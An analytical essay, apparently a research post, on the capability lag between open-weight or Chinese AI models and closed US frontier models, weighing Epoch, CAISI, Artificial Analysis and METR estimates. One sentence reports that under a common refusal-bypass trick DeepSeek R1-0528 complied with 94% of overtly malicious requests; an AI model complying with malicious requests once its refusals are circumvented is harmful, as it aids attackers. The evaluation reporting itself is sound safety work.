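In October 2025 Epoch estimated that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of 3.5 months, which it rounded down to three in its headline. The 90% confidence interval was 1.1 to 5.3 months, and the average score gap was seven points. Epoch's estimate of the gap between US and Chinese models, which included releases up to mid-December, averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. Both estimates use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and go back to 2023. Epoch also remarked that the US–China gap closely resembled the gap between open and closed models, so it seems odd that one average is twice the other.

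Most of the difference probably comes from the rule for deciding when a follower has caught up. The October estimate accepted any score that was not significantly lower than the leader's, while the US–China estimate required the scores to be within one point. At the end of December 2025, Qwen3 Thinking was 1.5 points behind o3, so under the one-point rule it had not caught up, and its lag was 8.5 months, measured from o3's release. But its plausible range, 141.9 to 148.4, overlaps heavily with those of o3 and Grok 4. Under a significance test it would very probably count as level with both, and its lag would be 4.8 months, measured from GPT-5's release.

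The averaging differs too. For the October figure, Epoch took each capability level that both groups had reached and measured how long open models had taken to reach it. The best open model with a score at that point was R1-0528, so every level above it was left out, including that of o3, which no open model had matched after more than six months. Gaps that have not yet closed are often the long ones, and the day-by-day count Epoch used for the United States and China includes them. Epoch warned that the October data lacked scores for several recent open models and so made the current gap look larger than it was. The warning was correct, although the model it named first, gpt-oss-120b, later scored below R1-0528.

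The leading open models also changed over this period, since Meta's Llama models were among the best in 2023 and early 2024. When *How far behind are open models* counts only Chinese open models, the gap is notably larger than for all open models before July 2024 and almost the same afterward.

Of the two figures, seven months better describes how long an advance stays exclusive. The three-month figure relies on a lenient test and leaves out advances that had not yet been matched. When Epoch updated the open-weight estimate in May 2026, it switched to day-by-day counting but kept a lenient matching rule.

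### What had narrowed by December 2025

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published on 30 September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four US models on 19 benchmarks. The best US model won on almost all of them. Its lead was largest in software engineering and hacking, where it solved over 20% more tasks than DeepSeek V3.1, the strongest of the three. The DeepSeek models were also much easier to misuse. When testers used a common trick for getting round refusals, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models.

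The US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates". The scores are less one-sided than that. In November CAISI added Kimi K2 Thinking, which it judged the most capable Chinese model at its release, and NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* sets it beside the earlier models. These are some of the results, in per cent of tasks solved:

| Test | DeepSeek-R1 (Jan 2025) | DeepSeek V3.1 (Aug 2025) | Kimi K2 Thinking (Nov 2025) | Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | GPT-5 (Aug 2025) |
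|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 87.5 | 89.0 | 89.3 | 90.2 | 89.8 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 72.6 | 79.3 | 83.8 | 78.8 | 86.9 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 75.0 | 86.2 | 93.1 | 82.2 | 91.8 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 58.3 | 77.6 | 84.3 | 66.7 | 91.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 25.4 | 54.8 | 56.2 | 66.7 | 63.0 |
| CVE-Bench (exploiting known flaws) | 26.7 | 36.7 | 50.5 | 66.7 | 65.6 |
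| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | 16.7 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 46.9 | 73.5 |

On knowledge and mathematics, the gap had shrunk to a few points, and Kimi K2 Thinking narrowly beat GPT-5 on one mathematics test within three months of GPT-5's release. Scores on MMLU-Pro hardly differ among these models, so parity there means little. On all three agentic tests, in which a model works through many steps with software tools, Kimi K2 Thinking still trailed Claude Opus 4, which was five and a half months older. CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking only a modest improvement on V3.1, which fits most of the results, but its 14-point gain on CVE-Bench is more than modest.

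According to Epoch, by August 2025 a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier, although developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks.

A model seven months behind the frontier at the end of 2025 was considerably further behind in capability than one seven months behind in 2023, because frontier models were improving faster. Epoch AI estimates that their rate of improvement rose by 90% in April 2024.

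## How far behind are open-weight and Chinese models in 2026?

On most general measures, the best open-weight model of 2026 has been two to six months behind the best closed models. On tests with private questions, the lag is closer to eight or ten months. A Chinese company made the leading open-weight model throughout the year, so these figures also roughly describe how far China trails the United States. The lag has widened or narrowed with each release, and the evidence that it is shrinking overall is weaker than the summer's headlines suggested.

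### January to May

In its latest general estimate, published on 29 May, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed by an average of four months from January to May, or six under the stricter matching rule. The average score gap was 8 ECI points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. Epoch AI compares this gap with the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. That interval is closer to the six-month estimate than to the four-month headline figure.

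The top closed and open-weight scores each rose by a little over five points between 1 January and 28 May 2026, so the gap was just under eight points on both dates. On 1 January the best closed model, GPT-5.2 Pro, had 154.19 points and the best open-weight model, DeepSeek-V3.2, had 146.46. On 28 May GPT-5.5 Pro had 159.35 and Kimi K2.6 had 151.60. In between, the gap fell to 6.0 points when Kimi K2.5 came out in late January and reached 9.5 in March, after OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro.

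Epoch AI thinks its method may understate the true gap, for two reasons. Open-weight models do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more for public ones. Leading closed developers also hold back some of their strongest models.

*How far behind are open models*, an analysis of score thresholds on 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. Some of that difference may be an artefact. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, where a faulty installation can lower a model's scores without anyone noticing. OpenAI also had some access to FrontierMath, one of the private mathematics tests, which may have raised the closed models' scores. However, the analysis speculates that the lag on real work is longer still, because large closed developers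 have more varied data and more feedback from business customers.

### GLM-5.2 and the US government's tests

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June. In its July assessment, CAISI called it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time of its release and judged its overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. That is a lag of just over six months.

CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own servers, in the slightly compressed form that Z.ai apparently serves to customers. To check the installation, it reproduced two of Z.ai's published results. It tested the US models with their external safety filters switched off so blocked requests would not lower their scores. On the mathematics tests it used a prompt that Z.ai supplied, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. A difference of a few points between two models can therefore come from the test set-up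 alone.

These are the results outside hacking, in per cent. Claude Mythos Preview is a closed model that Anthropic released to a limited group of users in April.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (rewriting a program in another language) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
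| FrontierScience (olympiad-level science) | 74.5 | 73.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 95.5 | 96.4 | 97.3 | 96.4 | 97.7 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 97.8 | 95.7 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 95.0 |

School mathematics tests no longer distinguish these models, but on PortBench, a private test written by CAISI, GLM-5.2 scored little more than half as high as GPT-5.5. Z.ai had rated GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI accepted that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but the model scored significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's private software test.

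GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro score within a few points of each other on every row of the July table. Yet CAISI had judged V4-Pro comparable to GPT-5, a lag of eight months, and it judged GLM-5.2 comparable to a US model four months newer, a lag of six. GLM-5.2 was better at hacking puzzles, which explains part of the difference. The choice of tests probably explains part too, because the May results included an abstract reasoning benchmark on which V4-Pro did badly, and the July table has none. The drop from eight months to six is therefore weak evidence that China was catching up.

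On the Artificial Analysis index the same model looked closer. yaroslavvb matched GLM-5.2 to GPT-5.4, which OpenAI had released 3.4 months earlier.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July and promised to release the weights by 27 July. The next day, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that US officials and AI leaders had until then taken comfort in estimates that the US led by six to twelve months. K3 had beaten the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models, Claude Fable 5 (37 days old) and GPT-5.6 Sol (a week old), at building web pages on Arena, a site where people compare models' work and vote for the better one. Artificial Analysis ranked K3 third in the world.

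The most careful reply came from the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. In Moonshot's published results on 35 benchmarks, K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. But 24 of the benchmarks tested vision or agentic work, none tested long documents, cyber or biological knowledge, and hardly any tested serious mathematics. The results supported the claim that K3 was comparable to the US leaders at coding, but little beyond that.

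scaling01 then measured the lag on two indexes, with a bracket for each. The shorter end counts from the first frontier model above K3, and the longer end from the last one below it. On the Artificial Analysis index the bracket was 1.2 to 1.6 months. On the ECI, using a preliminary score of 155.5, it was 4.4 to 5.3 months. Agentic work and short coding tasks made up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index at the time, and K3 was strongest there. On FrontierMath it was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older.

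Epoch AI later raised its preliminary score for K3 by nearly two points, but the new score was still below GPT-5.4 Pro's. The ECI lag on announcement day was therefore still at least 4.4 months.

scaling01 also estimated when a Chinese model would reach the level of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced on 7 April. Mythos Preview had no ECI score, so scaling01 derived one of about 161 from Anthropic's own version of the index. The trend line through China's frontier models reaches 161 in March 2027, eleven months after Mythos Preview. Trend lines for Moonshot and Z.ai alone reach it in late December 2026, after a little under nine months. These forward-looking lags are longer than the backward-looking lag of about five months mostly because of the jump that Mythos Preview made.

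By mid-September, K3 had fallen from third to ninth in Artificial Analysis's rankings, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

### Does each catch-up take half as long?

In August SemiAnalysis argued that the lead of closed models grows and shrinks in cycles. A closed developer makes a research advance and pulls ahead, the others work out what it did, and the gap closes until the next advance. To compare the cycles, SemiAnalysis divided the history of language models into three eras and chose separate tests for each.

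The catch-up time in each era runs from the first leading closed model to the first open model that matched it:

- **Early scaling.** Llama 3.1-405B passed GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024. OpenAI had released GPT-3.5 Turbo in March 2023, so this took nearly 17 months.
- **Reasoning.** DeepSeek's updated R1 matched o1-preview's generation in May 2025, after 8.5 months.
- **Agentic.** Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 in April 2026, after 4.8 months.

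The halving that SemiAnalysis calls remarkably consistent rests on three data points, and the third depends on a debatable choice. SemiAnalysis starts the agentic era with Opus 4.5 because most experts regard it as the first reliable agent. GPT-5.2 came out 17 days later and scored higher on SemiAnalysis's own four agentic tests, and no open model passed it until GLM-5.2, six months later. Counting from GPT-5.2 gives lags of 17, 8.5 and 6 months, so the lag still shrinks but no longer halves each time. CAISI's different tests also matched GLM-5.2 to GPT-5.2, which makes six months the better-supported figure for that era.

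Followers can match the first model of an era sooner without getting closer to the newest one, because leading models are also coming out more often. Anthropic and OpenAI together released one every 51 days on average in the agentic era, down from 120 days in the reasoning era and 213 in the first era. By the time Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5, Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, the latter four days before.

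Kimi K3 scored above Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis's composite, but the firm's staff still prefer Fable for daily work, partly because Anthropic's surrounding software is better and partly because developers can train on close imitations of public tests. SemiAnalysis rejects the argument that safety-testing delays to closed releases make followers look quicker in the agentic era than they are, because such delays are not new. OpenAI released GPT-4 218 days after finishing its training, while SemiAnalysis puts the delay between the end of training for Mythos and the release of Fable at only 114 days.

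In June, Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) fitted a straight line to open models' shrinking lag on the Artificial Analysis index since summer 2024. Extended forward, the line reached zero on about 3 December.

### The position in early December

On 3 December Sebastian Raschka published a fresh measurement, and the lag was 93 days.

Raschka used the Artificial Analysis Progress Index because the firm's better-known Intelligence Index changes its tests between versions. The Progress Index applies item response theory to all the firm's evaluations, according to Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends*, so it puts models from 2024 and 2026 on one scale. For each major open-weight release, Raschka took the day its weights became public and looked back to the first day a publicly available closed model had an equal or higher score. The same rule gives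 the shorter end of scaling01's bracket.

| Open-weight model | Days behind when the weights came out | Where the count starts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B (July 2024) | 71 | 13 May 2024, the release of GPT-4o |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 130 | 12 September 2024, the release of o1-preview |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 95 | 23 April 2026, the release of GPT-5.5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | 64 | 1 September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 |
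| Amazon Ergo (December 2026) | 175 | 9 June 2026, Claude Fable 5 |

Raschka names the matching closed model only for the last two. The other starting points come from counting back from the release dates, assuming that Moonshot kept to its planned date of 27 July for Kimi K3. Several flagship models were roughly two to six months behind when their weights came out, and the gap showed no steady trend over two and a half years.

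On 3 December Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 368 points. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score of any open-weight model, 337, and was 93 days behind, up from 64 when its weights were released. The best US open-weight model, Ergo, had 323 points and was 177 days behind. A company that uses open-weight models but won't use Chinese ones is therefore a further 84 days behind.

The date a model's weights are released also matters when comparing countries. Moonshot had been selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro since 23 October. Counting from that date, China trailed the United States by 52 days. Earlier in October, Zhang Yaqin, who heads an AI research institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, had estimated the gap at two to three months, which was about right on this index.

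Raschka's data also put an upper limit on one forward-looking lag. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than Fable 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June, so an open-weight model took at most 148 days (4.9 months) to pass Fable 5. That is more than twice Kimi K3.1 Pro's backward-looking lag of 64 days on the same date, but shorter than scaling01's trend lines implied for Mythos Preview, whose estimated ECI was only about one point above Fable 5's. The two analyses use different indexes, so scaling01's forecast may still prove right on the ECI.

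Epoch AI has not updated its general estimate since May. The newer entries in *Open-weight models*, a list of its research on the subject, each cover a single domain. In September it tested models' spatial reasoning on 60 photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The best score had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models were about seven months behind. In October it estimated a lag of six to seven months in cyber abilities. Both lags are longer than Epoch's four-month average and much longer than Raschka's 93 days.

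### Gaps stated in per cent

News reports often give the gap as a small percentage. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reported in July that Chinese models trailed by 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to Bloomberg Intelligence. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3%. That figure also came from Bloomberg Intelligence, which updated it after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. The same article cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which had the best US model ahead by 2.7% in March.

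Bloomberg Intelligence and Stanford evidently measured different things, since a 2.7% gap in March is inconsistent with a 9% gap in May. Neither figure can be converted into a lag in months.

The 2026 AI Index's figure of 2.7% probably comes from Arena, as the previous year's comparison did. Arena rates models much as chess federations rate players, and the best models have about 1,500 points. A 2.7% lead would then be about 40 points, which means voters prefer the leader's answer about 56% of the time. But a percentage gap needs a scale with a meaningful zero, and Arena's has none. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would cut the gap to 1.6% and leave the 56% unchanged.

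Scores that do have a natural zero, such as the share of tasks solved, depend on how hard the tasks are. In CAISI's July results, GLM-5.2 was 1.4% behind GPT-5.5 on OTIS-AIME and 47% behind on PortBench. An index made mostly of easy tests will therefore show a small gap, and replacing them with harder tests can widen the gap even if no model changes. Artificial Analysis had moved to a harder set of tests by 27 October, less than three weeks after China Daily's article. In its ranking that day, the best open-weight model was more than 30% behind the frontier.

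Even on a good scale, converting a score gap into months depends on how fast the frontier is moving. The average gap of 8 ECI points in early 2026 equals about seven months of progress at the current pace, but would have equalled 16 months at the slower pace of 2023 and 2024. Raschka's figures show the same effect. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 8% below Fable 5.2 and Ergo was 12% below it, but Ergo's lag was nearly twice as long as Kimi's.

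### When a constant lag means a growing distance

Even if the lag stays at four months for years, the trailing models might fall further behind in ability, because the frontier advances more in each four-month period than in the one before.

METR's time horizons make this concrete, since they measure ability in hours of skilled human work. On 20 November 2026 METR reported that the time horizon on its mostly software tasks doubles about every 3.6 months. If the frontier's horizon is H(t), the horizon t months from now is

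H(t) = H(0) × 2^(t/3.6)

A follower that is L months behind on the same curve has the horizon H(t − L), so at any time t the leader's horizon is 2^(L/3.6) times as long. A four-month lag makes it 2.2 times as long, and an eight-month lag makes it 4.7 times as long.

The factor is sensitive to the doubling time. scaling01 used four months, which gives 2.0 and 4.0. In March 2025 METR had put the doubling time at about seven months, averaged over the previous six years. The table applies both of METR's rates to lags from this year:

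| Lag | Factor if horizons double every 7 months | Factor if they double every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 64 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro when its weights came out) | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 93 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December) | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 4 months (Epoch AI's average) | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 177 days (Amazon Ergo on 3 December) | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| 8 months (low end for private benchmarks) | 2.2 | 4.7 |

Faster progress therefore turns the same lag in months into a larger gap in ability. A four-month lag now is about as large a gap as an eight-month lag was at the old pace, so a follower that halved its lag as the pace doubled would be no closer in ability.

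The gap in hours grows even if the doubling time and the lag in months stay the same. METR reports that public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours. A follower four months behind would manage tasks of about 12 hours, a shortfall of about 15 hours. After another year at the same pace, the leader's horizon would be about 270 hours and the follower's about 125, so the shortfall would have grown tenfold while the lag stayed at four months. The newsletter Interconnects describes a commercial version of this gap, in which the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible and open models are always catching up.

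Someone worried about a particular ability, such as finding flaws in widely used software, needs to know the lag, because the ability spreads when a follower reaches that fixed level, however far ahead the leader has moved by then. A government that wants to know how much more work its own AI systems could do than a rival's needs the factor. Some users need neither. A reader of *How far behind are open models* commented that an experienced programmer who checks every change may be well served by an open model at the level of Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, however far the frontier advances.

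The conversion assumes that a lag measured on a general index also holds for time horizons, but a rough check suggests that the time-horizon lag can be longer. Another comment on that analysis reports that METR measured a time horizon of 58 minutes for the November 2025 version of Kimi K2. That is about level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was more than eight months older. On the ECI, the same model was less than seven months behind.

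It also assumes that followers stay on the leaders' curve, only later. The scores from January to May fit that assumption well, but scaling01's trends for individual companies fit it less well. Moonshot and OpenAI were gaining ECI points at similar rates, 13.8 and 14.3 a year, but Anthropic was gaining 18.1, or 25 with Mythos Preview included. If Anthropic's pace held and set the frontier, the lag would lengthen. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, raised the prospect of Chinese models falling up to nine months behind, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

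Chinese progress may also depend on US progress. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, trace Chinese capabilities to two sources. The first is China's own chips, researchers and data, and the second is the United States, through smuggled chips, distillation from US models, espionage and Chinese researchers' use of US models. If US developers slowed down, China would have fewer new US advances to draw on, and its progress might slow too. Projecting today's trend forward would then overstate how quickly Chinese developers would catch up.

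## Why do estimates for the same model disagree?

When DeepSeek V4-Pro came out in April 2026, it was about two months behind the frontier by its developer's published scores, 2.2 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, and about eight months behind in US government tests. Most of the disagreement came from the choice of tests. V4-Pro matched US models two months older on well-known tests of mathematics, science and bug-fixing, but trailed them badly on harder, less familiar tests. An estimate can also shift by months depending on the rule for deciding when one model matches another, the software that testers run a model in, and the models that closed developers have not released.

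### Estimates for DeepSeek V4-Pro

DeepSeek published V4-Pro's weights on 24 April with its own test results, listed in Handy AI's *Model Drop*. The model did best at contest programming and competition mathematics. It scored 93.5% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the highest score in the comparison. Its rating on the contest site Codeforces was 3206, slightly above GPT-5.4's 3168. The widest gap was on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of short factual questions, where V4-Pro scored 57.9% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 75.6%.

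CAISI judged that, by DeepSeek's figures, V4-Pro would be about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then roughly two months old. DeepSeek's own technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), puts the model further behind, at 3 to 6 months, because V4-Pro beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on reasoning tests but fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In DeepSeek's internal tests of agentic work, V4-Pro came close to Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months old.

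| Basis of the estimate | Comparable closed model | Lag on 24 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's published scores, as CAISI read them | GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.6 to 2.6 months |
| Artificial Analysis index, as yaroslavvb counted | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
| DeepSeek's own estimate | Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 | 3 to 6 months |
| DeepSeek's internal agentic tests | Just below Claude Opus 4.5 | Just over 5 months |
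| Epoch Capabilities Index, September scores | Just below GPT-5 | 8.5 months |
| CAISI's nine benchmarks | GPT-5 | 8.5 months, which CAISI gives as about 8 |

yaroslavvb counts from the first closed model that scored at least as high as the open one. The same rule gives 8.5 months on the ECI, where V4-Pro has 149.24 points and GPT-5 was the first closed model above that. The two indexes therefore differ by more than six months even when the rule is the same, which leaves the tests and their weights as the explanation.

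### How CAISI tested the model

CAISI ran V4-Pro on nine benchmarks in five domains. It had fixed this set in advance, so V4-Pro's scores could not influence the choice. It ran the model on cloud servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and it checked the installation by reproducing DeepSeek's result on GPQA Diamond.

Two of the nine benchmarks were held out, meaning their questions are not public. One was PortBench, CAISI's own software-rewriting test, on which V4-Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The other was ARC-AGI-2, which consists of abstract reasoning puzzles. CAISI used a set of these puzzles that the ARC Prize Foundation shares with only a few outside parties, and V4-Pro scored 46% against 79% for GPT-5.5. But the two models were nearly level on mathematics.

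Because CAISI gives each domain the same weight, ARC-AGI-2 and CTF-Archive-Diamond, the only tests in their domains, each carry a fifth of the total. PortBench shares the software domain with SWE-bench Verified and carries a tenth. These three tests make up half the weight. The other six cover mathematics, science and fixing software bugs. The averages below, in per cent, apply CAISI's weights within each group:

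| Group of tests | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six tests of mathematics, science and bug-fixing | 86 | 86 | 91 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond, ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench | 40 | 56 | 76 |

V4-Pro matched Opus 4.6 on the six tests, as DeepSeek's figures suggest, and a tester who used only those would have found a lag of under three months. On the other three, it scored 16 points below Opus 4.6 and 36 below GPT-5.5. Those three tests account for about nine-tenths of the weighted gap between V4-Pro and GPT-5.5.

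The six tests are a poor guide to the lag because they are nearly saturated. GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller and cheaper OpenAI model, averages 83% on them, only eight points below GPT-5.5, but it scored 41% on PortBench, barely half of GPT-5.5's score. Saturated benchmarks show little difference between a small model and a flagship, so they also understate how far trailing models lag.

### The objections to CAISI's result

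In May, Brand and Lambert (2026) criticised the evaluation in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, in a passage that Brand mainly wrote. They argued that three benchmarks produce the large difference in scores and that each has a weakness.

The three tests do decide the result, but they are also the ones that still separate strong models from weaker ones. The weights are easier to criticize. ARC-AGI-2 alone counts for twice as much as PortBench, although PortBench's task, rewriting software, is much closer to what people pay models to do. CAISI's July assessment, which had no abstract reasoning test, put GLM-5.2 six months behind. GLM-5.2 scored about the same as V4-Pro outside hacking.

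CAISI estimated V4-Pro's hacking score from a subset of the puzzles, and the estimate may be too low. But even if V4-Pro had matched Opus 4.6 on hacking, it would still have trailed by 16 points on PortBench and 17 on ARC-AGI-2.

Brand and Lambert also noted that CAISI scores ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard. CAISI reports the average over tasks, which gives Opus 4.6 63% and GPT-5.5 79%. A commenter on the LessWrong analysis *How far behind are open models* gives official scores of about 69% and 85%. CAISI's method lowers both US models' scores by about six points. It probably lowers V4-Pro's score by a similar amount, so the gap between V4-Pro and the US models would stay about the same. A reader would overstate the gap only by comparing CAISI's 46% for V4-Pro with other models' official scores.

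ARC-AGI-2 has another weakness that could have raised the US scores. Testing a closed model requires sending the puzzles to its developer's servers, and the ARC Prize Foundation acknowledges that this carries some risk of leakage. CAISI ran V4-Pro on servers it controlled, so DeepSeek did not see the puzzles this way. Any leak would lengthen the measured lag, but nobody has shown that one occurred.

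Finally, Brand and Lambert compared CAISI's figure with the ECI, on which open models had stayed roughly three to seven months behind since DeepSeek-R1. V4-Pro had no ECI score when they wrote, but its September score was 0.76 points below GPT-5's. The ECI draws on far more benchmarks than CAISI did, and it also matches V4-Pro to GPT-5. This is good evidence for CAISI's eight-month estimate for V4-Pro.

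The V4-Pro figure is weaker as an estimate for China. CAISI called V4-Pro the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, but Kimi K2.6, which came out four days earlier, scores higher on the ECI and was only 5 to 6.5 months behind. Brand and Lambert themselves thought V4-Pro underdelivered for its size.

Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic doubt in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* Statisticians developed the standard methods for human test data, and data from AI benchmarks often differ from it. CAISI's version of IRT assumes that the abler of two models has better odds on every task. V4-Pro and Opus 4.6 do not fit that assumption well, because V4-Pro scored higher on all three mathematics tests and on FrontierScience, but lower on the other five tests. When two models differ like this, their combined scores depend heavily on which tasks the tester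 includes, and no mix of tasks is neutral.

### Private tests against public ones

*How far behind are open models* reports a lag of 4 to 6 months on nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on eight private ones, which is broader evidence than a single model can provide.

On most benchmarks, it sets a threshold at every five percentage points and measures how long after a closed model crosses each one an open model does too. If the same two models account for several thresholds on one benchmark, it counts the pair only once. It dates each data point to the open model's release.

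Few benchmarks have tested every important model, so the first model on record to cross a threshold may not be the first that could have. For each threshold, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 judge whether a missing model would probably have changed the interval much, and if so, they discarded the data point. They overruled some of its judgements, always to keep a data point it had rejected. The cleaned data therefore depend on many small judgements, although the researchers published the reasons for them.

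One commenter asked how Kimi K2.5 could be ten months behind on ARC-AGI-2. Grok 4, the oldest closed model the commenter listed as ahead of it, was less than seven months old when Kimi K2.5 came out. The researchers answered that Kimi K2.5 itself was less than ten months behind. However, it was also the first open model to cross a lower threshold that a closed model had passed about ten months earlier, and their estimate included that gap too.

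A new open model usually crosses several thresholds at once, and the highest gives the shortest interval. yaroslavvb and Raschka count only that one, whereas the study averages over all of them. If the frontier rises steadily, that average falls halfway between the follower's lag just before the release and its lag just after. The study's figures therefore resemble an average over time and will usually be longer than a lag measured on release day. This applies to public and private tests alike, so it cannot explain the difference between them.

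The private estimate may be somewhat too long because testers had not yet run the newest open models. The ARC Prize Foundation, for example, had not published a score for V4-Pro, and the researchers did not want to use CAISI's because CAISI had run the test differently. When asked, they agreed that with an official score of 40% or 52%, V4-Pro would close some intervals of about five months, counted from the closed models of November 2025, and others of eight to nine months. They had expected V4-Pro to shorten the gap more than it had, and said that scores like these could affect the results.

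The researchers also checked who had produced the scores. They found that only six of the 17 benchmarks, three public and three private, were fully independent and comparable.

- **Public tests.** Developers reported many of the scores on GSM8K, MMLU and MMLU-Pro themselves. On Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, every open model that set a mark did so with a self-reported score. Developers tend to report their models under favourable settings, so this probably shortens the lag.
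- **Private tests.** Closed developers may have had an advantage on four of the eight, namely the two versions of ARC-AGI and the two of FrontierMath, to most of whose problems OpenAI has access. This would lengthen the lag, as would faulty outside hosting of open models.

The winner's curse also lengthens the estimated lag. The first model to cross a threshold has often been a little lucky, and closed models have had more chances to be lucky because most benchmarks test more closed models than open ones.

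So the true difference between public and private tests may be smaller than the roughly four months the study reports, but it is unlikely to be zero. CAISI tested V4-Pro on its own installation, which rules out a faulty host, and also found near-parity on familiar public tests and a wide gap on PortBench.

### Training towards the tests

The pattern probably arises because followers tune their models more closely to public benchmarks. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, presumes that the leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than the leading US ones because they want to seem close behind the best closed models. Lambert calls it naive to explain their whole position this way, since the models are strong and do unexpectedly well on many obscure tests. But they fall far behind on WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2, and users notice that they are less robust,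 for instance when a long session forces a restart with a fresh context.

A developer can train a model towards a test without seeing the answers, by building similar practice tasks with automatic checks and rewarding the model for solving them. Lambert expects Chinese developers to keep up on any test for which someone can build such tasks. Their scores therefore reflect real gains on that kind of task, but are a poor guide to performance on work for which nobody has built practice tasks yet, such as work in accounting, law or health care.

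Closed developers also tune their models to benchmarks. Lambert's example is Gemini 3, which had outstanding benchmark scores but little presence in the agentic tools people were using. If a closed model's score overstates its usefulness, a lag counted from its release comes out too long. Kimi K2.6's shortest ECI lag, five months, is counted from the release of Gemini 3 Pro. Tuning by followers has the opposite effect, shortening the measured lag, and the private-test results suggest that followers tune more.

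The weights inside an index can magnify the effect. Doubleword found that the lag on the Artificial Analysis index was shrinking towards zero, then repeated the calculation for 18 separate measures from the same firm. The average lag across those measures stayed just under five months from 2024 onward. The lag fell from 15 months to one or two on the coding measure, but grew moderately on most of the others. In mid-2026, the composite index on its own showed rapid convergence, most of it due to coding.

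### Agent software and token budgets

In agentic tests, a model works inside a program that passes it information, runs its commands and decides when to stop. CAISI used the same plain program for every model, with a budget per task of 500,000 tokens (short pieces of text) on SWE-bench Verified and one million on PortBench and the hacking puzzles, counting some kinds of token more heavily than others. Testing every model under the same conditions makes the scores comparable, but it can also keep some models from performing at their best.

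Brand and Lambert objected that both CAISI and the ECI rely on simple set-ups, while developers train their models to work inside richer software such as Claude Code or OpenCode. They contrasted the poor results on porting software in such tests with a port of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, that changed a million lines to move it to a new language. They wanted testers to run each model in the software that suits it, with instructions written for that model.

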